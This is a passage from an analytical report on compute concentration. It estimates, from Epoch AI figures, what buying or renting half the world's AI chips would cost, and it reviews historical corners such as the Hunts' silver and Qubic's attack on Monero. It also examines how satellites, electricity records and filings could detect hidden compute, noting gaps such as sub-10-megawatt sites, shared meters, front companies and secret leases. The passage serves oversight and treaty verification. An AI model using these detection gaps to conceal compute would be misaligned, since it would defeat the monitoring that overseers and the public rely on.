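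The brothers had borrowed heavily against their silver. On March 27 the price fell below $11 and they couldn't meet their brokers' demands for cash. A group of banks arranged a $1.1 billion loan to contain the damage. The Hunts lost more than $1 billion. In 1988 the jury awarded over $130 million to a Peruvian state company that had lost money on silver. Both brothers filed for bankruptcy that year.

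A buyer of AI chips would face less new supply at short notice, since households don't have old H100s to sell. But the buyer would depend just as much on suppliers and governments that can change the terms once they see who is buying.

### OpenAI's memory agreements

On October 1, 2025, OpenAI announced agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply memory for Stargate, its programme of giant data centres. The two South Korean companies make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers. The stated target was 900,000 wafers a month. Each wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into hundreds of chips.

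The target equalled 40% of world DRAM capacity, which was about 2.25 million wafers a month. That figure alarmed other buyers, but it compares future demand with present capacity. If the suppliers had met the target entirely from new factories, OpenAI's share would have been 29% of the enlarged total.

The agreements were letters of intent, which state a plan and normally oblige nobody to buy or sell. The announcement gave no price or delivery schedule, and by the end of 2025 neither supplier had announced a firm order of that size. OpenAI had therefore spent almost nothing to gain a place in the queue and perhaps some bargaining power, but it had no enforceable claim on 40% of the world's memory.

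Each supplier knew who its customer was. Some technology commentators later claimed, citing unnamed industry sources, that neither supplier knew during the talks how much the other was promising. If so, the secret lasted only until the announcement gave the combined figure. A customer that never announced its plans could have hidden the total from its two suppliers for longer, though each would still have known about its own order.

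Memory prices rose steeply afterwards. Samsung's contract price for a common 32-gigabyte server module went from $149 in September to $239 in November, according to Reuters. OpenAI's letters can explain only part of this. Suppliers had begun raising prices before October, as they moved production to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips and phased out older products, and other cloud companies were placing large orders too. The letters took no chips off the market in those two months, so they could have raised prices only by frightening other buyers into ordering early. Prices alone don't show how much of the increase came from that fear and how much from the shortage already under way.

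### Qubic and Monero

Monero is a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. Computers called miners compete to add blocks of payments to its shared record, and the winner of each block receives new coins. Anyone with more than half of the mining power can outpace everyone else, reject their blocks and reverse recent payments.

In the summer of 2025 Qubic, another cryptocurrency project, announced that it would try to get that majority as a demonstration. It had started mining Monero in May, and it attracted miners by paying them in its own tokens, which were sometimes worth more than the Monero they could have earned directly. On August 12 it claimed to have succeeded, after replacing six blocks. In September it replaced 18 and reversed more than a hundred payments. Researchers who later reconstructed the campaign from Monero's records found that Qubic had caused this serious disruption without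 ever sustaining a majority. Its average share during its attacks was between 23% and 34%.

The attack on Monero probably cost far less than the widely repeated estimate of $75 million a day. The network pays miners 0.6 coins every two minutes, or 432 a day, worth about $115,000 at the time. Miners as a group can't spend much more than that for long without losing money.

The economist Eric Budish built a model on this point in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018). New miners join as long as mining is profitable, so in the end

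***N* × *c* = *R***

where *N* is the number of machines, *c* is the daily cost of running one, including its rental, and *R* is the total daily reward. An attacker who rents slightly more than *N* additional machines has a majority, and for *t* days this costs

**Rental outlay = *N* × *c* × *t* = *R* × *t***

For Monero, the rent is about $115,000 a day. An attacker who buys the machines must instead pay *N* times the price of one machine. If half of the daily cost pays for equipment that lasts three years, the equipment would cost about $63 million, or about 550 times the daily rent.

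The net cost can be lower still, because the attacker collects the new coins. If the currency keeps its value, those coins cover nearly all of the attack's cost. An attack that destroys confidence in the currency would also destroy the value of machines that can only mine it, and Budish argues that this risk helps protect Bitcoin, whose miners use specialised chips. An attacker who rents the machines doesn't bear that loss. Monero has less of this protection because it is designed to run on ordinary processors, which keep their value for other work.

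The model assumes that someone will rent out that many machines at the usual price. Qubic avoided part of this problem by recruiting miners who were already working on Monero. Each miner who switched moved computing power from the rest of the network to Qubic, so Qubic needed only half of the existing machines rather than an equal number of new ones. By the same logic, its one third of the network cost perhaps $40,000 a day, before counting the coins it mined.

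Renting AI chips is also much cheaper than buying them if the renter needs them only briefly. But unlike a majority of mining power, a majority of AI chips doesn't automatically give power over the rest. The renter can use only the chips in the contract, and their owner may be able to cut off access.

### The cases nobody knows about

| Buyer and target | Share when the public learned | Time taken | How it came to light | Cost | Outcome |
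|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche, VW | 74.1%, including options | 39 months | Buyer's announcement | €15.7 billion paper loss in a week, then a gain of at least €6 billion | Majority of votes, but VW took over Porsche's car business |
| LVMH, Hermès | 14.2%, then 17.1% | 33 months from the first swap | Buyer's announcement | €1.16 billion for the swap shares; €8 million fine | No control; €2.81 billion gain |
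| Musk, Twitter | Over 9% | 9 weeks | Late filing | $2.6 billion; $1.5 million penalty | Bought the company |
| Situational Awareness, SharonAI | 19.9%, later 21.1%, including warrants | About 3 months | Ordinary filings | Not public | Unclear whether it kept the stake |
| Hunts, silver | Perhaps a third of private holdings | About 6 months | Known to traders and the exchange | Over $1 billion lost | Rule changes, then bankruptcy |
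| OpenAI, memory wafers | Target equal to 40% of capacity | Not public | Joint announcement | No announced price | No firm order of that size announced by the end of 2025 |
| Qubic, Monero | About a third | About 3 months | Announced in advance | Perhaps $40,000 a day before rewards | Brief disruption |

In all four share purchases, the buyer revealed the stake, so these cases don't show how long Porsche or LVMH could have kept theirs hidden, or how many other buyers did. The table also leaves out any accumulation that never came to light or that the buyer quietly gave up.

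Looking only at exposed buyers makes secrets seem shorter-lived than they are. Suppose hidden buyers face a 20% chance of exposure each year, and those who last five years sell their holdings and are never found. About a third would escape. The rest would be exposed in the third year on average, and a historian who knew only those cases would conclude that secrets rarely last. Yet at the same yearly risk, buyers who kept going would stay hidden until the fifth year on average. Flannery Associates bought farmland for about five years before its backers became known, so it could have been an unusually patient buyer or a fairly typical one.

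Known cases probably overstate the cost as well. Allen and colleagues could trace Porsche's options only because prosecutors had seized its records, and prosecutors investigated because the scheme had ended in a market panic. They would not have seized the records of a buyer with less debt and a rising share price.

The evidence is more complete for stakes that somebody has used than for stakes held in reserve or computing power under private contract. A shareholder who replaces a listed company's board has to cast votes, and other shareholders will notice the change even if they don't know who is behind it. The holder of a computing contract can use that computing power without a vote.

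## Estimates of AI computing power: what a majority would cost

No public register lists the world's AI chips or records who owns or rents them. The best substitute is a set of estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, based on sales figures, company filings and satellite images. By these estimates, a newcomer would have had to spend about $1 trillion to get half of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. The price has risen since, because the world's stock of AI chips more than doubles every year.

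### How Epoch AI counts chips

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The conversion is based on how many simple calculations per second each chip is rated to do. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Actual performance depends on the task, so half of the H100-equivalents may not be exactly half of the useful computing power.

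The total comes mainly from the sellers' revenue and estimates of what each chip costs. For most chip models, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom. The estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. In March 2026, new figures from Amazon led Epoch AI to cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. That removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, more than Elon Musk's AI company was using at the end of 2025.

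Estimating who owns the chips takes more guesswork. Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides the purchases using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's investment spending. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the middle result and a range. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that outside investors may own part of a data centre that it credits to a technology company, and that lenders may hold the chips as collateral. The estimates are therefore a better guide to who runs the chips than to who owns or finances them. They also leave out chips smuggled into China.

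The researchers often start from electricity to estimate how much computing power a company uses. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill and typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because its main input is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

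### Who owns the chips and who uses them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owned about 5 million, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The five largest owners, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

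Use is spread more widely. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column assumes 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

| Developer | Use at the end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
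| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Google owned about three times as much computing power as its AI laboratory used. About half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs services such as search and advertising.

A buyer who acquired every chip not held by the five largest owners would still have only 29% of existing chips. To reach half, the buyer would have to persuade at least one of the five to sell a large share of its chips. Google and two or three of the others could instead form a majority by merging, without buying any chips. Hadshar's hypothetical merger works this way, although competition agencies would have to allow it.

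### The price of half

Suppose other owners keep all their chips, a stock of *S*, and a buyer adds new ones until she has a share *s* of the enlarged total. She needs

**Total holding = *s* × *S* / (1 − *s*)**

For half, she needs as many chips as everyone else has together. For two thirds, she needs twice as many.

Epoch AI puts the cost of New Carlisle, an Indiana data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion. It has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, which is $50,000 and about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At those rates, a newcomer who wanted half of all AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have needed 20 million H100-equivalents, costing $1 trillion and using 31 gigawatts. Google already had 5 million and would have needed 15 million to match everyone else, so it would have had to buy 10 million for $500 billion.

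| Share wanted | Newcomer buys (million) | Newcomer's outlay ($ billion) | Google buys (million) | Google's outlay ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 10 | 500 | 2.5 | 125 |
| Half | 20 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
| Two thirds | 40 | 2,000 | 25 | 1,250 |

Electricity may be harder to obtain than the money. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026 had a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

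Google's TPUs probably amount to between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. This uncertainty makes little difference to what Google would pay to reach half, which stays between about $475 billion and $545 billion.

The cost per unit matters more. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio had cost $18 billion for 691 megawatts, according to TechSpot. That is about $26 billion per gigawatt, compared with $32 billion at New Carlisle. Companies that design their own chips also pay much less for them. In Epoch AI's price data, an H100 costs $25,000, while Google pays its supplier about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which has nearly the same rated speed. These prices exclude servers, networks and buildings, which make up most of the cost at New Carlisle. Still, $500 billion is probably too high for Google, and a newcomer who had to buy from Nvidia would not get the same savings.

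The cost would be higher by late 2026. The world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that rate continues, the total will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The industry is on course to invest nearly $1 trillion a year to add about 32 million of them, or roughly $31,000 each. A newcomer would need $1.6 trillion at that price to build enough to own half the new total, or $2.6 trillion at New Carlisle's price. Google would need between $0.8 trillion and $1.3 trillion if it still owned a quarter.

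Even Google would struggle to pay that out of earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the five largest owners were on track to invest more than the cash their operations generate in the third quarter of 2026.

The company Davidson describes, which secures its lead by buying "the vast majority" of AI computing power, would need far more. A newcomer would have to add nine times the existing stock to hold 90% of the total, which would cost about $14.5 trillion at the lower price.

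### Taking chips from other buyers

These figures assume that factories can make the extra chips, but chips are scarce. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that American AI companies cannot get enough of them. A newcomer would have to outbid other customers, and each chip she bought would leave one fewer for them.

This reduces the number she needs. If the world's stock multiplies by *g* each year and she buys a fraction *f* of all new chips, then after *t* years

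**Share = *f* × (1 − 1 / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>)**

With *g* at 2.6, she could reach half in one year by buying 81% of all new chips. Over two years she would need 59%, and over three years 53%. The one-year plan takes 26 million H100-equivalents instead of 52 million. At $31,000 each, those 26 million would cost about $800 billion, but she would have to pay more than that because all the other buyers, including companies that had already promised computing power to their customers, would be competing for the remaining fifth of the supply.

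### Why a share shrinks

Someone who bought half of the world's AI chips and then stopped would own 19% after one year and 7% after two, if the world's stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year. A half stake in a company, by contrast, would not shrink unless the company issued new shares. To keep half of the chips, the buyer would have to buy half of all new ones every year, which would have cost about $500 billion in 2026.

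Growth in AI computing power may slow. The computing power of newly sold chips has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If the total stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, a buyer who acquired half of it and then stopped buying would still own a third after one year.

A company can also gain share just by growing faster than the rest of the industry. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naïve, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power between them. Theirs quadruples each year while the world's total triples, so their joint share rises by a third annually:

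| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint share | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The two companies compete with each other, so a joint majority would not give either of them control. But one company could reach a majority alone. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's computing power grew as fast as its spending, and the world's total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, Anthropic's share would rise from 7% of the total to half in about four and a half years.

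That is a long time to sustain such growth. A company that already used most of the world's chips could grow only as fast as the chip industry, and fourfold growth would then require total investment to more than double every year. Competitors would also try to keep up. Even so, growth seems a more plausible route to a majority than a trillion-dollar purchase, because customers and investors pay for it as it happens and each new contract has an ordinary commercial explanation.

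### Renting instead of buying

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its competitor SpaceXAI, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The contract moved nearly 2% of the world's running AI computing power from SpaceXAI to Anthropic.

If Anthropic's payments covered only Colossus 1, the rent would be $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, as much as one cost to build at New Carlisle. The true rate is lower because the deal also includes part of Colossus 2, though Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid only about $1.95 an hour, or $17,000 a year, in 2024.

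A renter who wanted half of the computing power running at the end of 2025 would have needed 8 million H100-equivalents, because whatever she rented would no longer be available to others. The two rates give a rough range:

| Rent per H100-equivalent | One month ($ billion) | One year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $17,000 a year | 11 | 136 |
| $50,000 a year | 33 | 400 |

Several people could afford a month's rent at either rate. Finding enough chips to rent would be much harder, because long-term contracts already cover much of the supply. The renter would have to buy out other customers, and those whose businesses depended on the chips could demand far more than the rent.

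An owner who rented out 20 million H100-equivalents at $17,000 a year each would take in $340 billion a year before paying for electricity and staff. That would recover the $1 trillion outlay in about three years, but putting so much computing power on the market at once would drive rents down.

Rents for AI chips respond strongly to demand. By May 2026 hourly prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. At the pace in its illustration, their joint share would have grown by only two or three percentage points by then. They may not explain the whole increase, because demand for freely downloadable models was probably rising too. Still, if a shift of a few points can contribute to a 30% rise, a rush to rent half of the world's chips would probably push rents up several times over. Fixed-price contracts would protect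 customers from the increase, so a patient renter could save a lot by signing long ones early.

### Companies that every chip depends on

If the stock of AI computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, chips that don't exist yet will make up 62% of it after one year and 85% after two. Someone who decided which customers got the new chips could therefore quickly shift the balance of computing power without owning any chips.

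A few suppliers could do this. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the leading AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that this memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor had limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the processors themselves had.

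In theory, buying a majority of one of these suppliers costs less than buying the chips. In the price list for a $100 billion company, a 51% stake bought through a public offer cost about 72% of the company's market value. ASML was worth roughly $400 billion in late 2025, so at that rate the same stake would have cost about $290 billion. For TSMC, worth more than $1 trillion, it would have cost over $720 billion. Shares also keep their value better than chips do, so the net cost could be even lower.

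Neither company is really for sale, though. A Dutch foundation has the right to buy enough special shares in ASML to match all the existing votes, which would cut a 51% holding to about 26% of the votes. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC and reviews large foreign purchases. Governments can also step in after a sale. In 2025 a Dutch court suspended the chief executive of the chipmaker Nexperia and put almost all its shares under independent management, although the Chinese company Wingtech had owned it for years.

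Controlling a supplier would also give a buyer less power than the supplier's market position suggests. TSMC could keep making chips for years with the ASML machines it already has. A buyer who controlled one memory maker would still face two competitors. If TSMC withheld chips from Nvidia and Google to favour a single customer, it would lose most of its AI revenue and break its contracts, and the American government would almost certainly intervene. CNAS already wants tighter controls on high-bandwidth memory and closer cooperation among allied governments on the chip supply chain.

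Nvidia has some of this power today. Its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so in a shortage, its choice of which customers to supply first affects every developer that relies on them. Google depends less on Nvidia because it has its own chips, called TPUs. In the third quarter of 2026, its partner Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

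A customer can get part of the advantage of owning a supplier by reserving supplies early, as OpenAI tried to do with its memory agreements in 2025. That costs much less than buying the supplier, but the supplier can still sell the rest of its output to competitors, and a government can still decide where the chips may go.

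## Detection studies: how early a large hidden share would be noticed

Someone who acquires chips instead of shares avoids the filings that reveal shareholders' stakes, and price-based alarms miss even activist investors. But chips need buildings, electricity and cooling, and somebody has to deliver, finance and repair them. Researchers who want to enforce future AI treaties have studied how well outsiders can follow these traces. By their estimates, it is very unlikely that anyone could secretly own most of the world's AI chips. The same methods would be much worse at detecting someone who secretly controls chips that other companies own.

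### Chips without a known owner

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's inventories to work out how much computing power an undeclared owner could have. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A single hidden owner with all 3.36 million would have about 17% of the total.

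The true limit is probably lower. CoreWeave, a cloud company in this "other" category, had 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to Epoch AI. At the ratio Epoch AI used for OpenAI, that is almost 0.8 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of the rest too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, or 5% of the total.

The accounting is imprecise, though. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, the same amount that Koopmanschap and Barten think is missing. If the estimate of traced holdings were 10% too high, the "other" category would grow to 4.9 million, or 24% of the total.

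A limit calculated for 2025 may not hold in later years either. Nvidia's data-centre sales to customers other than the largest cloud and internet companies rose 195% in the year to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A hidden owner would probably be among these customers, who now account for 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

### What satellites can find

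Researchers often know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites with only about 15% of the world's chips. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites. By December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

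A search usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a permit. The researchers then check satellite images for three things that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and fans, and use a model based on hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much power the computers use. They divide that by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. At one Google building in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document.

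Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts probably has between 70 and 140. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch first calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook the building's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Satellite images can also help check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between announcements and visible activity at sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates. But the images can't show the chips inside a building. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, so a search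 for hidden AI chips would turn up many ordinary data centres.

There is plenty of time to notice a large site, because those Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. Small sites are harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, while smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings.

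The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to deliberately hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule it out.

### Why hiding a large share is hard

Suppose a newcomer wanted 10 million H100-equivalents, which would have given her a third of the world's total at the end of 2025. She would need about 1,000 sites to keep each one below the satellite limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Together, her sites would use at least 10 gigawatts, almost as much as New York City at its peak.

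Each site would need builders, an electricity supplier and technicians, and any of them might talk. If each of *n* sites has the same independent chance *p* of exposure in a year, then

**Chance that every site stays secret for a year = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>**

If each of 1,000 sites has a 1% chance of being exposed, the chance that all of them stay secret is about 0.004%. Even at 0.1% per site, at least one would probably be exposed within a year. One exposed site would not necessarily reveal the others, but it would give investigators a supplier, a bank and a company name to follow.

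The buyer would also have to get 10 million chips. At the end of 2025, that was three times the number in the whole "other" category, so chipmakers and analysts would have had to misattribute millions of them.

### Electricity records

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) studied groups of as few as 16 H100s. With cooling, 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night than during the day. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load in a typical month. If the same proportion held for the roughly 490,000 American buildings of that size, a search would raise about 3,700 false alarms, few enough to inspect. But the sample is mostly university and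 public buildings, so the true number could be quite different.

Utilities already find hidden loads this way. According to court filings, Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than about 3.8 kilowatts on average, a seventh of what 16 H100s would use. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by 2011, at what Parshall estimates were 3,000 to 4,800 sites. The utility, BC Hydro, could estimate the total fairly well long before it could find most of the growers. It was catching perhaps a tenth of them each year until it installed smart meters, which it credits with cutting theft by more than 80%.

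Almost all of Parshall's cases involved theft or businesses that paid household rates, so the utilities were losing money and had a reason to look. A data centre that pays its bills on a commercial account gives them no such reason, and Parshall thinks they would find it only if a regulator asked them to search. Reports from people also matter as much as data analysis. In 2013 five British electricity suppliers got 24% of their leads on theft from tip-offs, police and other sources, and 8% from data analysis.

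Bitcoin mining in China is a reason not to be too confident that a large hidden share would be noticed early. After the government ordered a crackdown in 2021, records from mining pools showed almost no Chinese activity in August but 22.3% of the world's total in September, which Cambridge researchers attributed to significant underground mining. Those miners had many different owners, but a determined state had still failed to shut down a large amount of computing.

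A site can also escape these records by sharing a larger customer's meter. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts at random. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site, they need roughly

**Visits = 3 × possible hosts / hidden sites**

In Parshall's example, 130 groups of 16 chips are hidden among 235,000 possible hosts. Finding one group would take about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year over two years. American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

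A large hidden share would be easier to find than a small one, because it would need more hidden sites and fewer places would be big enough to hide them. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites use enough electricity to mask even 2,048 chips. At that number per site, hiding 10 million chips would take almost 5,000 sites. The chips would also need about 625,000 repairs a year, at Parshall's rate of one for every 16 chips. So far, this kind of inspection exists only in treaty proposals.

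### Paper trails

Someone who builds large sites openly has to file documents before the chips arrive. Data centres need permission to connect to the grid, and in the United States their backup generators usually need air-quality permits that list the generators' capacity. Some applications include blueprints. These documents can give more than a year's warning, but the applicant may be an unfamiliar subsidiary, and companies change their plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds that sales records from makers of specialised data-centre equipment could reveal a hidden site.

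Borrowing also leaves records, because lenders want to know who will pay the rent. Meta's financing for its Hyperion data centre combines private equity with project finance, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb*. Publicly traded debt comes with disclosures, but private lenders can keep what they learn private.

Listed cloud companies also report their backlog, the value of contracts they have signed but not yet fulfilled. At the $17,000 a year that Anthropic paid for each H100-equivalent in 2024, renting 10 million would cost $170 billion a year. Even if the renter split this among several cloud companies, their backlogs would jump. But companies can report their backlog without naming the customers, and analysts would probably attribute the jump to the AI boom.

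Chipmakers must disclose when a customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, but they don't have to name the customer. In August 2025, a month after its quarter ended, Nvidia reported that two customers had provided 23% and 16% of its revenue, up from 14% and 11% for the top two a year earlier (Fortune, 2025). In the quarter to July 2026, one customer provided 16% (EconoTimes, *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*, 2026). Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion (NVIDIA, *Quarterly Results*, 2026), so that customer spent about $15 billion in three months.

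These figures cover direct customers, which NVIDIA's *Segment Information* describes as including distributors and manufacturers. The 16% customer may be a company that assembles servers for dozens of buyers, and a final buyer who used several assemblers might never appear in them. The 10% disclosure threshold is also high, at $11.6 billion of NVIDIA's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter to October 2026. If NVIDIA supplies about 60% of new AI computing power, a customer just below the threshold could be getting about 6% of the world's new supply.

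Export controls give sellers a reason to check who is behind an order. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Operators now have to find out whether a large customer is Chinese, but the rule gives them no reason to check whether the same person controls two American customers.

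### What smugglers pay for secrecy

Chip smuggling is the best evidence on the cost of acquiring chips secretly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's total, spread among many buyers.

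Indictments and press investigations account for only about 280,000 of these, and some of the allegations may be false. Epoch AI had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. It assumed a detection rate of about 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and treated anything from 10% to 80% as plausible. A separate estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells, gave a similar total. But journalists can find those sellers because they have to advertise to customers, which someone who kept the chips for her own use would not have to do.

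Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Checks on customers don't always stop a shipment. A broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled.

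Official statistics can also reveal a discrepancy without identifying anyone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI published this comparison in September 2026, more than two years after some of the shipments.

Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One seller received $103 million for chips worth about $50 million at that price. Building 10 million H100-equivalents openly would have cost a newcomer about $500 billion at the end of 2025, roughly two thirds of it for computing equipment. The same markup on that equipment would add between $170 billion and $340 billion.

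The smuggling markup is a poor guide to what an American buyer would pay. Smugglers can charge it because they risk prison and because Chinese companies badly want chips they can't buy legally. A buyer who can legally own the chips and only wants to stay anonymous could use a front company, which costs far less. But a black market that has handled perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents in total could not supply 10 million at close to these prices.

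### Known chips, unknown direction

If five cloud companies each leased 2 million H100-equivalents to a different customer, and one person secretly controlled all five customers, she would direct half of the computing power that existed at the end of 2025 without owning any of it. Epoch AI's inventory would still list the chips under the cloud companies, satellite images would show the same buildings, and electricity meters would show the same load. The 17% limit on hidden ownership would not apply to her.

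Such arrangements are hard to trace even when nobody means to deceive. Microsoft, for example, rents computing power from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers. Epoch AI notes that the terms on which AI developers use a particular data centre are often secret. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues that distinguishes training an AI model from running one by the pattern of electricity use, but that pattern can't identify who ordered the work.

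A side agreement could be even harder to detect. If a chip owner privately promised to hand over its capacity on request, the parties would not have to transfer any money or computing work until the request came. Outsiders would learn of the promise only from an insider, a lawsuit or a regulator with the power to demand documents.

The leasing scheme's size makes it less plausible. At $17,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, each of the five customers would pay $34 billion a year and use more computing power than OpenAI did at the end of 2025. Cloud executives would want to know who they were dealing with, and an unfamiliar company that rented so much would soon attract journalists. Anyone secretly directing computing power on this scale would probably have to work through companies already expected to use enormous amounts of it, and hide who gives those companies their orders.

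An authority that collected all large computing contracts and the names of each customer's beneficial owners could add up the computing power that one person's affiliates rent. Even complete records would not show informal influence over a customer's managers.

### Comparing the signals

Lead times in the table are rough judgements, counted from the day the chips start running. A false alarm is a signal that points to an ordinary company.

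| Signal | Lead time | Coverage | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and permit applications | Often a year or more before | Large new sites; the applicant may be a front company | Many, because ordinary developers file the same papers |
| Satellite images | Months to three years before | Reliable above about 10 megawatts; cannot identify the user | Many, because other data centres look similar |
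| Debt filings and cloud backlogs | Months to years before | Mainly listed companies; customers often unnamed | Many during a boom |
| Chipmakers' customer disclosures | From months before to months after | Direct customers with at least 10% of revenue, unnamed | Many, because server assemblers also qualify |
| Seller's checks on customers | From before delivery to months after | Large or suspicious orders | Unknown |
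| Electricity records | Weeks to months after | Sites with their own meter, if a regulator asks | Under 1% of larger buildings in one sample |
| Trade statistics | Months to more than two years after | Shipments across borders | Some, because countries record trade differently |
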